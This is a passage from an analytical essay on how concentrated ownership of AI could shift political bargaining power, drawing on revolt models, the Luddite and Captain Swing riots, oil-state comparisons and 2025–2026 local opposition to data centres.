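| 80% | 29% | 50% | Never pays |
| 95% | 7% | 13% | Never pays |

As income becomes more concentrated, citizens have less to lose, so they can accept worse odds of a revolt succeeding. Acemoglu (2024), in the lecture slides *Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, assumes that a revolt always succeeds. Citizens then gain from revolting if the elite's share of income exceeds the share of output that the revolt would destroy.

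Capturing machines is very different from breaking them, as the last column shows. If machines produce 95% of output and rebels wreck them all, the rebels are left with the 5% they had before. Breaking machines, as rioters did in nineteenth-century England, may still frighten owners into concessions. Running a captured data centre would take engineers, electricity, passwords and perhaps the cooperation of the AI systems inside it.

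The condition also treats millions of citizens as one person. Suppose a successful revolt would be worth £10,000 to every citizen, whether or not she took part, and one more rebel would raise the chance of success by one in a million. Joining is then worth a penny to her, and she could be killed. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect citizens to pose a real threat only now and then, mostly during wars and economic crises. In an earlier article, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), they note that people lose less by revolting in a recession, when they have less income to give up. Mass unemployment caused by AI could keep that loss small for decades.

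### Why citizens may not accept a promise

An elite that faces a revolt can pay the citizens, use force or share power. Payment seems easiest, but the elite can stop paying once the threat has passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this a commitment problem in its background paper for the Nobel prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson.

A simplified form of Acemoglu's model, with invented numbers, gives an idea of how serious the problem is. The elite receives 50% of income and a revolt would destroy 30% of output, so the citizens will accept nothing worth less than an extra 20% of output every year. Everyone values next year's income at 90% of this year's. If the elite pays only in years when the citizens are able to revolt, it has to offer the following:

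| Chance that citizens can revolt in any one year | Payment needed in such a year |
|---|---|
| Certain | 20% of output |
| 1 in 2 | 36% |
| 1 in 3 | 50%, the elite's whole income |
| 1 in 10 | 105%, which is impossible |

If citizens rarely get the chance to revolt, they have to use it, because no single payment from the elite can make up for all the years without payment. The elite can prevent a revolt by giving citizens the vote, which lets them tax the elite every year, including years in which they could not have revolted.

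An elite might also keep a promise because it fears the next revolt. With the same numbers, it will keep paying 20% of output every year if the citizens have at least a 7% chance each year of being able to revolt. If the elite received 95% of income, the citizens would need 65% of output, and the elite would keep that promise only if that yearly chance were at least 24%. So surveillance that prevented people from organising could also lead the owners to break their promises.

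### Concessions and force

Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform that passed the next year won over the middle classes but gave workers very little, and without middle-class allies the workers could do nothing about it. AI owners could likewise divide their opponents by offering shares to engineers and officials and nothing to anyone else.

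Acemoglu and Robinson find similar pressure behind the extension of voting rights in Sweden. Crowds surrounded the chamber during the final vote on a reform in 1866, and a strike preceded another reform in 1909. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions elsewhere in Europe.

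These cases fit the theory, but a list of successful reforms leaves out the times when force worked. The Soviet Union crushed opposition in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and South Africa's white government stayed in power for decades by repressing protests.

Concentration makes revolt more tempting to people without capital, but it also makes force more tempting to the elite. Suppose that using force costs an elite a tenth of its income if it works and all of it if it fails. If the elite has an income of 50 and would have to give up 20 in a democracy, it does better to share power when force has more than a one in three chance of failing. If it has an income of 95 and would have to give up 65, it does better to use force unless the chance of failure is above 65%.

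Owners' willingness to use force also depends on what they own. Acemoglu and Robinson expect landowners to use force more readily than industrialists, because unrest does less harm to a field than to a factory whose owner needs willing workers. They also expect landowners to fear democracy more, since land is easier to tax. Like landowners, AI owners would not need willing workers. But a data centre is much easier to damage than a field, which gives its owner a reason to avoid conflict.

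### Strikes

The power of a strike depends on how much output it stops. When human drivers deliver all the parcels at Tern, the invented delivery company, a strike by all of them stops every delivery. If self-driving vans carry 80% of the parcels, the strike stops only the other 20%, and once the vans carry all of them, Tern has no drivers who could strike.

Workers can remain powerful for a long time if they do a critical job that machines cannot do. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a pay rise of roughly 62% over six years, and their new contract limited automation. The technicians who keep data centres running could have similar leverage in an AI economy, even if there were only a few thousand of them. Owners would have good reason to automate those jobs quickly, or to pay the technicians so well that they lost interest in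 helping everyone else.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that ending elites' dependence on workers would affect far more than wages. European elites accepted democracy and paid for public education and health care partly because they needed healthy, skilled workers and because riots and strikes interrupted production. Elites would lose both reasons if machines did the work.

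He also thinks AI companies could start strikes of their own. A company that supplied much of a country's cognitive work could threaten to cut the country off, or quietly give a critic a worse version of its system, which the critic might find hard to prove.

### Votes

People without work would not necessarily be powerless, because they could still vote, and a government that ignores most voters risks defeat. In Acemoglu's model, votes become more valuable as income becomes more concentrated, because the majority has more to tax.

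Suppose the elite is 1% of the population and a tax at rate *t* wastes *t*²/2 of output, so that a 40% tax wastes 8%. If the elite receives 40% of income, the majority chooses a 39% tax, and the elite loses 39% of its income after getting back its small share of the revenue. If the elite receives 95% of income, the majority chooses a 95% tax, and the elite loses 94%.

An elite with that much to lose would have a strong reason to end elections or control their results. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect democracy to be less secure in very unequal countries. But they also expect people to defend it, because parties and trade unions have invested in it and an elected government may have more control over the army.

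The elite might not need a coup to gain political power. Carvalho expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying, donations and persuasion. He adds that governments would lose income tax just as more people needed benefits, so they would have to agree on a new tax system with the AI industry, which could demand a say in how governments spent the revenue.

Elections could also survive without doing much for the poor. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which rival elites hold elections to share power among themselves, although they face no threat of revolt and redistribute nothing. Carvalho worries that AI could remove even this motive by giving the most powerful people a common interest in ending elections.

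One proposal is to choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils and several countries still choose juries. These legislators would have no election campaigns for an AI company to finance. The company could still offer them well-paid jobs after their terms, so the method would need strict rules on what they could accept later.

### Taxes and the comparison with oil states

A tax strike is a serious threat to a government that depends on its citizens' taxes, but less of a threat to a rentier state, which lives on income from an asset such as oil and needs little from its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could put governments everywhere in the rentier state's position. They expect governments and companies to invest less in people they no longer need, as do 80,000 Hours and Kulveit and colleagues.

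One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A government that received 75% of its revenue from a few AI companies could survive if everyone else refused to pay, but it would be in trouble if the companies refused.

Governments outside the United States and China might not get tax from AI companies. Carvalho points out that an AI company could register its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its foreign subsidiaries so much to use it that they report hardly any profit. He wants other democracies to develop their own AI systems, partly so that they still have something to tax.

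Citizens of oil states fare very differently from one country to another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison is a little unfair, because Oman was already exporting oil in the late 1960s and Equatorial Guinea became a major producer only in the 1990s. Still, Equatorial Guinea's government could have saved many more children with that much money.

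The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, believe that oil-rich rulers spend money on their people when they fear losing power. This fits Oman, whose sultan was fighting a rebellion in Dhofar province when he began building schools and clinics. It also supports Acemoglu and Robinson's view that threats can produce concessions even where the state does not need people's taxes.

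Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a state with advanced AI, which could detect nearly every plot and defeat armed rebels with cheap drones. They add that a ruler who shares income out of fear can return to repression later.

They find more hope in Norway, which saved much of its oil income in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. In a study they cite, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is the best evidence that elections could still constrain governments in an AI economy. However, Norwegians kept their jobs, their income taxes and their ability to strike, so their institutions faced a much easier test.

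Critics of the comparison with oil object that oil keeps its value in the ground, while an AI model soon loses its lead to a better or cheaper one. Its owner has to keep investing and cannot simply collect rent. If competition reduced AI companies' profits to 1% of sales, as in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, the companies would collect little rent. But the owners of chips, land and power stations might collect the rent instead, and a government could live on their taxes just as well.

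Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in one respect. Because oil runs out, Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and its people's skills. A government that relied on AI would have no such reason, since AI would not run out.

### Boycotts

Oil states sell most of their oil to foreigners, but AI companies also need customers at home. A boycott might therefore work where a strike would not. Its effect depends on the company's profit margin and how much of its revenue comes from ordinary people.

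If households provide 10% of an AI company's revenue and half of them stop buying, the company loses 5% of its revenue. With a profit margin of 1%, it makes a loss unless it can cut its costs by at least 4% of its former revenue. With a margin of 40%, it remains very profitable. Competition among AI companies would make boycotts more powerful by thinning margins and letting customers switch to a rival.

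Boycotts would lose their force if households stopped mattering as customers. Drago and Laine imagine companies that sell mainly to one another and to governments, building data centres, weapons or spacecraft for a few very rich people. People without wages would have little spending to withhold. If they also depended on AI for medical advice or schooling, a boycott would hurt them more than it hurt the company.

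### Soldiers and surveillance

An elite can use force only if somebody carries out its orders. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had orders to fire on protesters joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

Automation reduces the number of people who can refuse an order. Suppose an illegal crackdown needs 100 people and each has a 2% chance of refusing or warning the public. The chance that all 100 obey is 13%. If five people with drones can do the same job, the chance that all five obey is 90%. In practice, refusals spread from one soldier to the next, so a large force is even less reliable than this calculation suggests.

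Engineers could design police and military systems to reject unlawful orders. But whoever controls the software might be able to remove the restriction, and it's much harder to get 100 soldiers to obey such orders.

The evidence so far concerns surveillance more than armed robots. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped suppress further unrest. They also found that China exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. Police officers still have to make arrests, though, and success against local protests does not mean cameras could stop a nationwide uprising.

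Carvalho also expects entertainment to reduce protest. If AI can give people virtual worlds far more pleasant than their own lives, many may lose interest in protesting, even without police threats.

### How concentration could break democratic institutions

Carvalho combines these changes in a worst case that he calls a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences. It begins with decisions that could each seem sensible at the time. A government that fears China and badly needs economic growth exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. It helps finance them, protects them from spies and limits competition so that the leading companies can move faster.

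Cheap finance and light regulation then let the companies buy energy suppliers, chip makers and businesses that use AI. Once firms that stay independent have dismissed their staff and reorganised around one supplier's system, the supplier can raise its price until it takes most of their profit, as Tern's supplier did.

A few people could control a large part of such an economy with fairly little money. In Carvalho's example, someone buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and those ten buy 51% stakes in smaller ones. The buyer then controls companies worth $300 billion. Carvalho puts the investment at $90 billion, but the buyer pays only $51 billion of it because the companies pay for the later purchases.

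In the last stage, the owners hardly need the rest of society. A family that owns a car factory today has to hire workers, sell cars and pay taxes. With good enough robots, it could convert the factory to make household robots that grow its food and build its houses. It would pay no wages and sell nothing, so most existing taxes would collect nothing from it. Even feudal lords had to deal with their stewards, clerks and blacksmiths. Carvalho fears that owners who never met anyone outside their circle would lose all sympathy for other people and let public schools, health care and eventually elections disappear.

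The last stage is the least convincing, because even an automated estate would need metals, chips and spare parts from other estates, and a government could tax that trade or the land. The early stages are easier to believe. When Carvalho wrote in January 2025, the White House had just hosted the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion project by OpenAI and its partners to build AI infrastructure.

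Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy that considers how much of the whole economy a person or company controls, as well as their share of a single market. However, he accepts that even cheap AI from many suppliers could make workers unnecessary. Breaking up the AI companies would make it harder for any one of them to dominate a government, but it would not restore the bargaining power workers had from being able to strike.

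### Whether growth makes concessions cheap

If AI made a country much richer, the owners of AI could keep everyone else comfortable at little cost. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000 while everyone else's total pay falls from 60 to 50. The owners could make up the loss by giving up 10, or 1% of output.

This would barely change the revolt condition. The citizens' share would rise from 5% to 6%, and if a revolt destroyed 30% of output, they would need a 9% chance of success instead of 7% for it to be worthwhile. But the condition gives every pound equal weight, while most people value an extra pound less as they get richer. Someone who lives as well as she did before therefore has a lot to lose from a failed revolt, even if a successful one would make her many times richer.

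Cheap concessions could therefore prevent unrest, but their low cost alone gives the owners no reason to make them. Equatorial Guinea's government, for example, could easily have afforded better clinics but did not provide them.

### Keys to computing power

Citizens might keep some leverage if they controlled part of the computing power that AI needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a government which hands out wealth can later withhold it. The paper suggests that states also give each person a unique digital key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. Citizens could then refuse to make their portions available, much as workers can now refuse to work.

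Suppose the keys cover 60% of a country's computing power, and a third of the holders refuse to activate theirs. A fifth of the country's computing power then stands idle. If output fell by the same proportion, a month's refusal would reduce the year's output by about 1.7%. The owners could not replace the strikers, because nobody else's key would work on the idle chips.

The leverage would depend on the length of the leases. A worker can usually resign within weeks, but a citizen who had leased out her key for 20 years would have nothing left to withhold. Poor people would be the most likely to accept such a lease for cash. Limiting leases to, say, three months would protect their leverage, but it would also make the computing power less valuable to businesses that need a steady supply.

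Owners could also get around the keys by building data centres abroad or adding new chips that need no key. The government could cancel the keys if it controlled the system that issued them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the idea in only a few sentences and do not explain how to prevent any of this. A citizen could use her key without anyone's permission, which makes it more than a promise of money. But like the vote, the keys would need courts, officials and engineers willing to defend them. Citizens would have to demand the keys while strikes and elections could still put pressure on AI owners, who would have little reason to accept them later.

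## What machine-breaking achieved in nineteenth-century England

In the early nineteenth century most English workers could not vote, and until 1824 the law forbade them to form trade unions. Some put pressure on their employers by smashing or burning machines, as the Luddites did from 1811 to 1816 and farm labourers did in the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. These cases give some idea of what people without capital can gain by destroying capital that others own.

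### The Luddites

The Luddites signed their threatening letters with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire they were mostly framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated frames, a machine invented more than 200 years earlier. They wanted employers to stop cutting piece rates, hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and selling cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. They did not want to get rid of the frames themselves. They broke those of employers who refused and often spared the rest. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called this "collective bargaining by riot".

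In Yorkshire, croppers objected to the machines themselves. They finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and they attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that could replace them.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In March 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime to break a stocking frame, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a while, but a bill to regulate the trade failed in the House of Lords in 1812 after passing the Commons. The croppers, who opposed gig mills, did worse. By one count at the time, Yorkshire had 5 gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817.

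### The Captain Swing riots

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Farm labourers did it by hand in winter, beating the grain with a flail, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. The threshing machine, invented in 1786, made each worker about five times as productive with horse power and ten times with water power. Farmers could employ women and boys to run it. The machine was expensive and unreliable at first, but it spread faster after 1810.

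In August 1830, after a poor harvest, labourers in Kent began to riot. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, demanded money and higher wages, and sent letters signed in the name of the mythical Captain Swing. Between August and December they attacked 514 threshing machines. Many farmers agreed to pay a minimum wage. The army eventually put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out only 19.

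Historians disagree about how far machines caused the riots. In *Rage against the machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2018) quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors, who think that others have greatly exaggerated workers' fear of machines in both the Luddite and the Swing riots. Other possible causes of the Swing riots include competition for work from Irish migrants, strain on the poor relief system, and news of a revolution in Paris.

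### Counting threshing machines

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to test whether the machines mattered. Nobody had kept a register of threshing machines, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". Advertisements for farms for sale or to let often listed the farm's equipment. In July 1829, for example, the *Sherborne Mercury* advertised a farm at Ashprington in Devon with a threshing machine. One manufacturer also published the names and villages of his customers. The search produced 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, and Caprettini and Voth added machines described in government surveys of agriculture.

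Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others. After adjusting for differences such as population density and distance from the first riot, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots in a parish. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

Part of this link would exist even if nobody minded the machines much, because crowds can break machines only where there are some. But most of the additional incidents were of other kinds, such as arson and threatening letters, according to the appendix to *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2019), a late draft of the article.

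The machines reduced winter work. In 574 parishes with figures for 1834, unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and this gap was about 2 points wider in parishes with a machine. The published article calls these figures winter unemployment rates, but its table gives an average winter rate of 12.8%, so they must be differences between winter and summer.

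### What clay soil reveals

The comparison between parishes could still mislead. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Something else, such as a harsh landlord, could have caused both the machines and the riots. The count of machines also missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had any advertisement that mentioned one.

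Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat. Heavy clay in Britain holds water and is hard to work, so farmers on clay grew less wheat and had less use for a machine. Fear of his labourers might keep a farmer from buying a machine, but it could not change the soil in his parish.

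The calculation has three steps:

1. On the trend line, a parish without heavy soil had 0.08 recorded machines, and a parish with nothing else had 0.04. The difference is 0.037.
2. The number of riots fell from about 0.41 to 0.21 between the same two parishes, a difference of 0.206.
3. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each recorded machine caused 0.206/0.037, or about 5.6 riots.

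With adjustments for other differences between parishes, the figure is 6.4 to 6.6.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too large to take literally, because the roughly 600 machines in the records would then account for over 3,800 riots, more than the roughly 3,000 in the data. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 10. It best describes parishes that bought machines because their soil suited wheat, where many labourers would have depended on threshing in winter. The estimate is also per recorded machine. If the records include only one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, each real machine would account for about 0.7 riots.

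The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Parishes with heavy soil were similar to the others in population density, poor relief and the share of people who worked on farms. They had also been no calmer before 1830, although newspapers reported so few earlier attacks that this check is fairly weak. In their 2018 summary, Caprettini and Voth found the same pattern using different instruments, the land's suitability for wheat and the supply of running water. This is good evidence against Mokyr's view of the Swing riots, but it does not settle the case of the Luddites, many of whom broke a kind of machine that their grandparents had used.

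### Other jobs, common land and poor relief

A labourer who lost his winter work could leave or protest. Leaving was easier near a manufacturing town, so Caprettini and Voth measured how far each parish was from the nearest of 15 such towns. In the closer half of parishes, those within about 74 km, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half.

Enclosure had the opposite effect. The link between machines and riots was markedly stronger where more land had been enclosed. Landowners had been turning common land, where labourers could keep a cow or a few sheep, into private fields. Without milk or animals to sell, a family depended on wages alone when the threshing work stopped.

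Soil is too weak an instrument within these smaller groups of parishes, so both results are simple comparisons, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive. Towns could have reduced rural unrest in other ways, such as by making it easier to send troops. The 2018 summary also reported that machines provoked less unrest in parishes with more generous poor relief, but the main text of the 2020 article omits this finding.

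### Whether the machines came back

Hobsbawm thought the labourers of 1830 had been the most effective machine-breakers, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. *Rage Against the Machines*, a 2017 working paper by Voth and Caprettini, seemed to confirm this. In the October 2019 revision, they calculated that a parish 32 km from the riots, the average distance, adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853 than a parish that had seen riots. The first parish also had a third more inventors with patents in the decade after the riots. According to the abstract, the riots slowed adoption and patenting "for decades".

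The published 2020 article does not mention this finding. Caprettini and Voth had already dropped it from the abstract and main text of their December 2019 draft, and they do not explain why. They may have cut it for space, since the journal publishes short articles, so its absence does not prove it wrong.

But the evidence that the riots delayed the threshing machine was always thinner than the evidence on what caused them. It did not use the soil instrument, so places with riots may have differed from other places in ways that also discouraged machines. The count again relied on advertisements, this time from eight selected years, and a farmer who had seen his neighbour's barn burn might have bought a machine and kept it out of the newspaper. The rioters plausibly delayed the machine in some places, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

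### The election of 1831

The riots may have had a larger effect on politics. Before 1832 at most 3% of the English population could vote, many constituencies were small market towns, and most of the new industrial cities had no member of Parliament of their own. The Whigs, who came to power under Earl Grey in November 1830, wanted a limited reform, and the Tories opposed it. In March 1831 the reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey called an election to get a safer majority, and the vote became in effect a referendum on the bill.

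Most of the riots happened between the elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used this timing to test Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power to prevent a revolt. They counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies, close enough for voters to have seen the fires or met the victims at market. The average was 9.5, but 35 constituencies had none. They then tested whether reformers did better in 1831 where there had been more riots, controlling for their results in 1826.

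The riots helped the reformers win seats. In the average constituency, the reformers' share of seats rose from 43% in 1830 to 57% in 1831, and by the simplest estimate the riots explain about half of that rise. Other methods gave effects two to five times as large. The largest effect is more than twice the actual rise, which implies that the reformers would have lost seats without the riots. That is hard to believe of a party that had just taken office with a popular bill, so the lower estimates seem safer.

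One of Aidt and Franck's other methods also used an instrument. The riots spread along the roads from Kent, so they used the travel time from each constituency to Sevenoaks, where the first riots in their data took place. Sevenoaks is close to London, and voters near the capital might have favoured reform anyway, so the estimates need to allow for each constituency's connection to London. The estimates are more credible because the riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots.

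Aidt and Franck find little sign that the rioting labourers had organised political aims, and a royal commission later attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment. Voters still saw the riots as a threat. A letter in the *Morning Post*, a Tory newspaper, described Captain Swing as a statesman who would use them to bring in universal suffrage.

The election was one of several obstacles to the bill. The Lords rejected it later in 1831, and it became law in June 1832, after unrest in the industrial towns that was supported and partly organised by middle-class reformers. Aidt and Franck's evidence does not cover those later stages.

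### Who gained the vote

The Reform Act gave the vote to town householders whose property was worth at least £10 a year and to rural tenants who paid at least £50 a year for their land. It also moved seats from nearly empty boroughs to industrial cities and the counties. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The new rural voters included tenant farmers, some of whom probably owned the machines that the rioters had broken.

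Farm labourers gained some wage increases in 1830, but nothing obliged farmers to keep paying the higher wages once the soldiers had arrived. In 1834 the reformed Parliament passed a new Poor Law, which tried to stop healthy people from getting relief outside the workhouse. Most labourers could not vote until after another reform in 1884.

### From threshing machines to data centres

Farmers in 1830 had reason to compromise with their labourers because they still needed them. A machine could thresh wheat in winter, but bringing in the harvest took many workers, so a farmer who defeated his labourers in November had to hire them again in August. The riots faded partly because there was more work in the spring of 1831. Owners of transformative AI might not need human workers in any season, so they might not have the same reason to compromise.

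Farmers also paid the local tax that supported the unemployed. Suppose a machine saved one farmer £30 a year in wages, and the parish then had to pay £20 a year in relief to the men he no longer employed. The farmers of the parish would gain only £10 between them, so as a group they would lose little by giving up the machine, and those without one would be better off. An AI company may pay nothing towards supporting the workers its customers dismiss in another country.

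Threshing machines were easy targets too. They stood in barns, often far from the nearest soldiers, and a small crowd could wreck one in an evening. A data centre has fences and guards, and if it burned down, copies of the software would survive and the owner could often move the work to another site. But a data centre costs far more to replace than a threshing machine, and its power lines are harder to guard than the building.

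The results on nearby jobs and common land are probably a better guide to an AI economy. If AI replaces one occupation at a time, people can move to other work, as labourers near Manchester could. If it replaces most occupations at once, nearly everyone will be like a labourer in a remote parish, and those without savings will be like the families who had lost the use of the common. Anger may also take a long time to show, so a few calm years after people lose their jobs would be weak evidence that they had accepted the loss. The riots came 44 years after the threshing machine was invented and about 20 years after it began to spread quickly, when bad weather and a poor harvest made a hard winter likely.

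The election result is harder to apply to AI. In 1831 the riots frightened people who could vote, but most rioters could not, so Parliament could respond by extending the vote, which it gave mostly to people who had not rioted. Where every adult can already vote, frightened voters might support a tax on AI owners, or they might just want more police. The voters of 1831 got both reform and repression, since the Whigs who extended the vote also sent the troops. Aidt and Franck also measured the effect of riots within 10 km of the voters, whereas AI owners could live thousands of kilometres from the people their machines had replaced.

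## Opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026

Unlike most of the farm labourers of 1830, people who oppose AI today can usually vote. In the United States, local governments also make most decisions about where companies may build data centres, so much of the opposition in 2025 and 2026 took place at council meetings and polling stations. Some workers won limits on automation through their unions, and a few people turned to violence.

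### Local refusals

In February 2026 the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to keep a data centre off a site where the city had once planned a park. The proposal had been public for less than two weeks, and the building would have been small for a data centre. More than 300 people came to the meeting, in a room that holds 80, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). More than 300 American cities, towns and counties have passed permanent or temporary bans on data centres.

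The number of groups that oppose data centres has grown quickly. In early 2025, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* listed 142 of them, though it looked at only 28 states. By March 2026 there were 833, and by June 843, in every state except Hawaii. Growth seems to have almost stopped by the spring, but the groups remained active. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that they held 142 protests in 42 states on one weekend in July.

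Local politicians have reason to listen. In November 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre.

### Where the $64 billion comes from

News reports often say that opponents have blocked or delayed $64 billion of data centres. The number comes from the first Data Center Watch report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025. Data Center Watch is a research project from 10a Labs, an AI security company, and sells detailed reports on the political risks to data centres. It counted $18 billion of projects as blocked, because authorities had stopped them or developers had withdrawn them, and another $46 billion as delayed, because developers were still seeking approval.

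Two projects make up 60% of the total. One is a $14 billion proposal in Arizona that the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby with the local mayor's support, but Data Center Watch treats it as a separate project and still counts the first as blocked. The other is a $24.7 billion development in Prince William County, Virginia, which the county had approved and opponents were fighting in court. Data Center Watch also warns that power supply and market conditions delay projects, so opponents did not cause all of the disruption.

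The figure is also out of date. Data Center Watch added $98 billion for a single quarter in its *Q2 2025 Update* and $130 billion for another in *Q1 2026*. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports an unrelated $64 billion from another tracker, Relae, for projects that opponents stopped in the third quarter of 2026. Local governments refused seven of those projects and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives about $130 billion for the same quarter.

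| Period | Tracker | What it counted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed, at least 75 projects | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch, in Tom's Hardware | Blocked or delayed, 45 projects | $68 billion |
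| July to September 2026 | Relae, in McLaren | Stopped, 16 projects | $64 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | $130 billion |

These totals can look large or small depending on the comparison. The $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026 exceeds the $49.3 billion that companies invested in American data centres during those months, according to Industrial Info (2026). But it is less than a tenth of the roughly $710 billion that four of the largest technology companies planned to spend over the year, and under 3% of the $2.48 trillion of data centres due to start construction between 2026 and 2028.

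The last comparison is the fairest, because a blocked project's value, like the pipeline's, is spending planned over several years. The original $64 billion is about 2.6% of the pipeline, and Heatmap's $260 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is about 10%. Even these percentages may overstate the loss, since developers announce many projects that they would never have built.

### Statewide pauses

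Maine's legislature passed a bill, LD 307, that would have made Maine the first state to ban large data centres. It would have stopped approvals for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026 because it made no exception for a $550 million project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay (IT Brew, *After Maine data center moratorium veto, one project expected to move forward*, 2026). Five days later the state House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds needed (Common Dreams, *Maine Lawmakers Fail to Override Mills' Data Center Ban Veto*).

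Mills set up an advisory council instead. The bill's sponsor said that any ordinary bill introduced in 2027 could not take effect until that November, when the vetoed pause would have ended (NEPM, *'Incredibly disappointed'*, 2026). The project in Jay had local support, but its developer had also solicited letters to give Mills "cover" for the veto, according to emails described in O'Connor's *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (2026).

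New York therefore went first. In July Governor Kathy Hochul paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more.

Texas imposed two pauses affecting data centres, and only one has clearly ended. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the state's main grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately suspended its first group study of large power users and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

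The first pause affected more than 1,800 waiting projects, about 90% of them data centres. Together they had asked for 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. Much of this requested demand was not real. Some developers had requested connections for the same project in several places, and when ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it put only 66 gigawatts in its top tier.

During the second pause, two campaign groups noticed that the environmental agency was still approving some permits, and the agency then shut down its automated filing system, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the effects on communities. By 16 November the agency was issuing permits again, although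 ERCOT's findings are not due until 10 December. Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026) reports that the first one appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project.

By 28 November nobody had announced an end to the pause on grid connections. Abbott's successor, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January and has promised to delay approvals until the legislature passes new laws.

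Governments elsewhere have imposed restrictions too. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale (very large) data centres. In Seoul, where residents of one district had protested for 172 days by mid-August, officials said proposed sites would need the consent of most people living within 200 metres.

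### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Electricity bills were already an election issue in November 2025. In Georgia, where the main power company had raised bills six times in two years, Democrats unseated two Republicans on the commission that regulates utilities, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers Looms* (2025).

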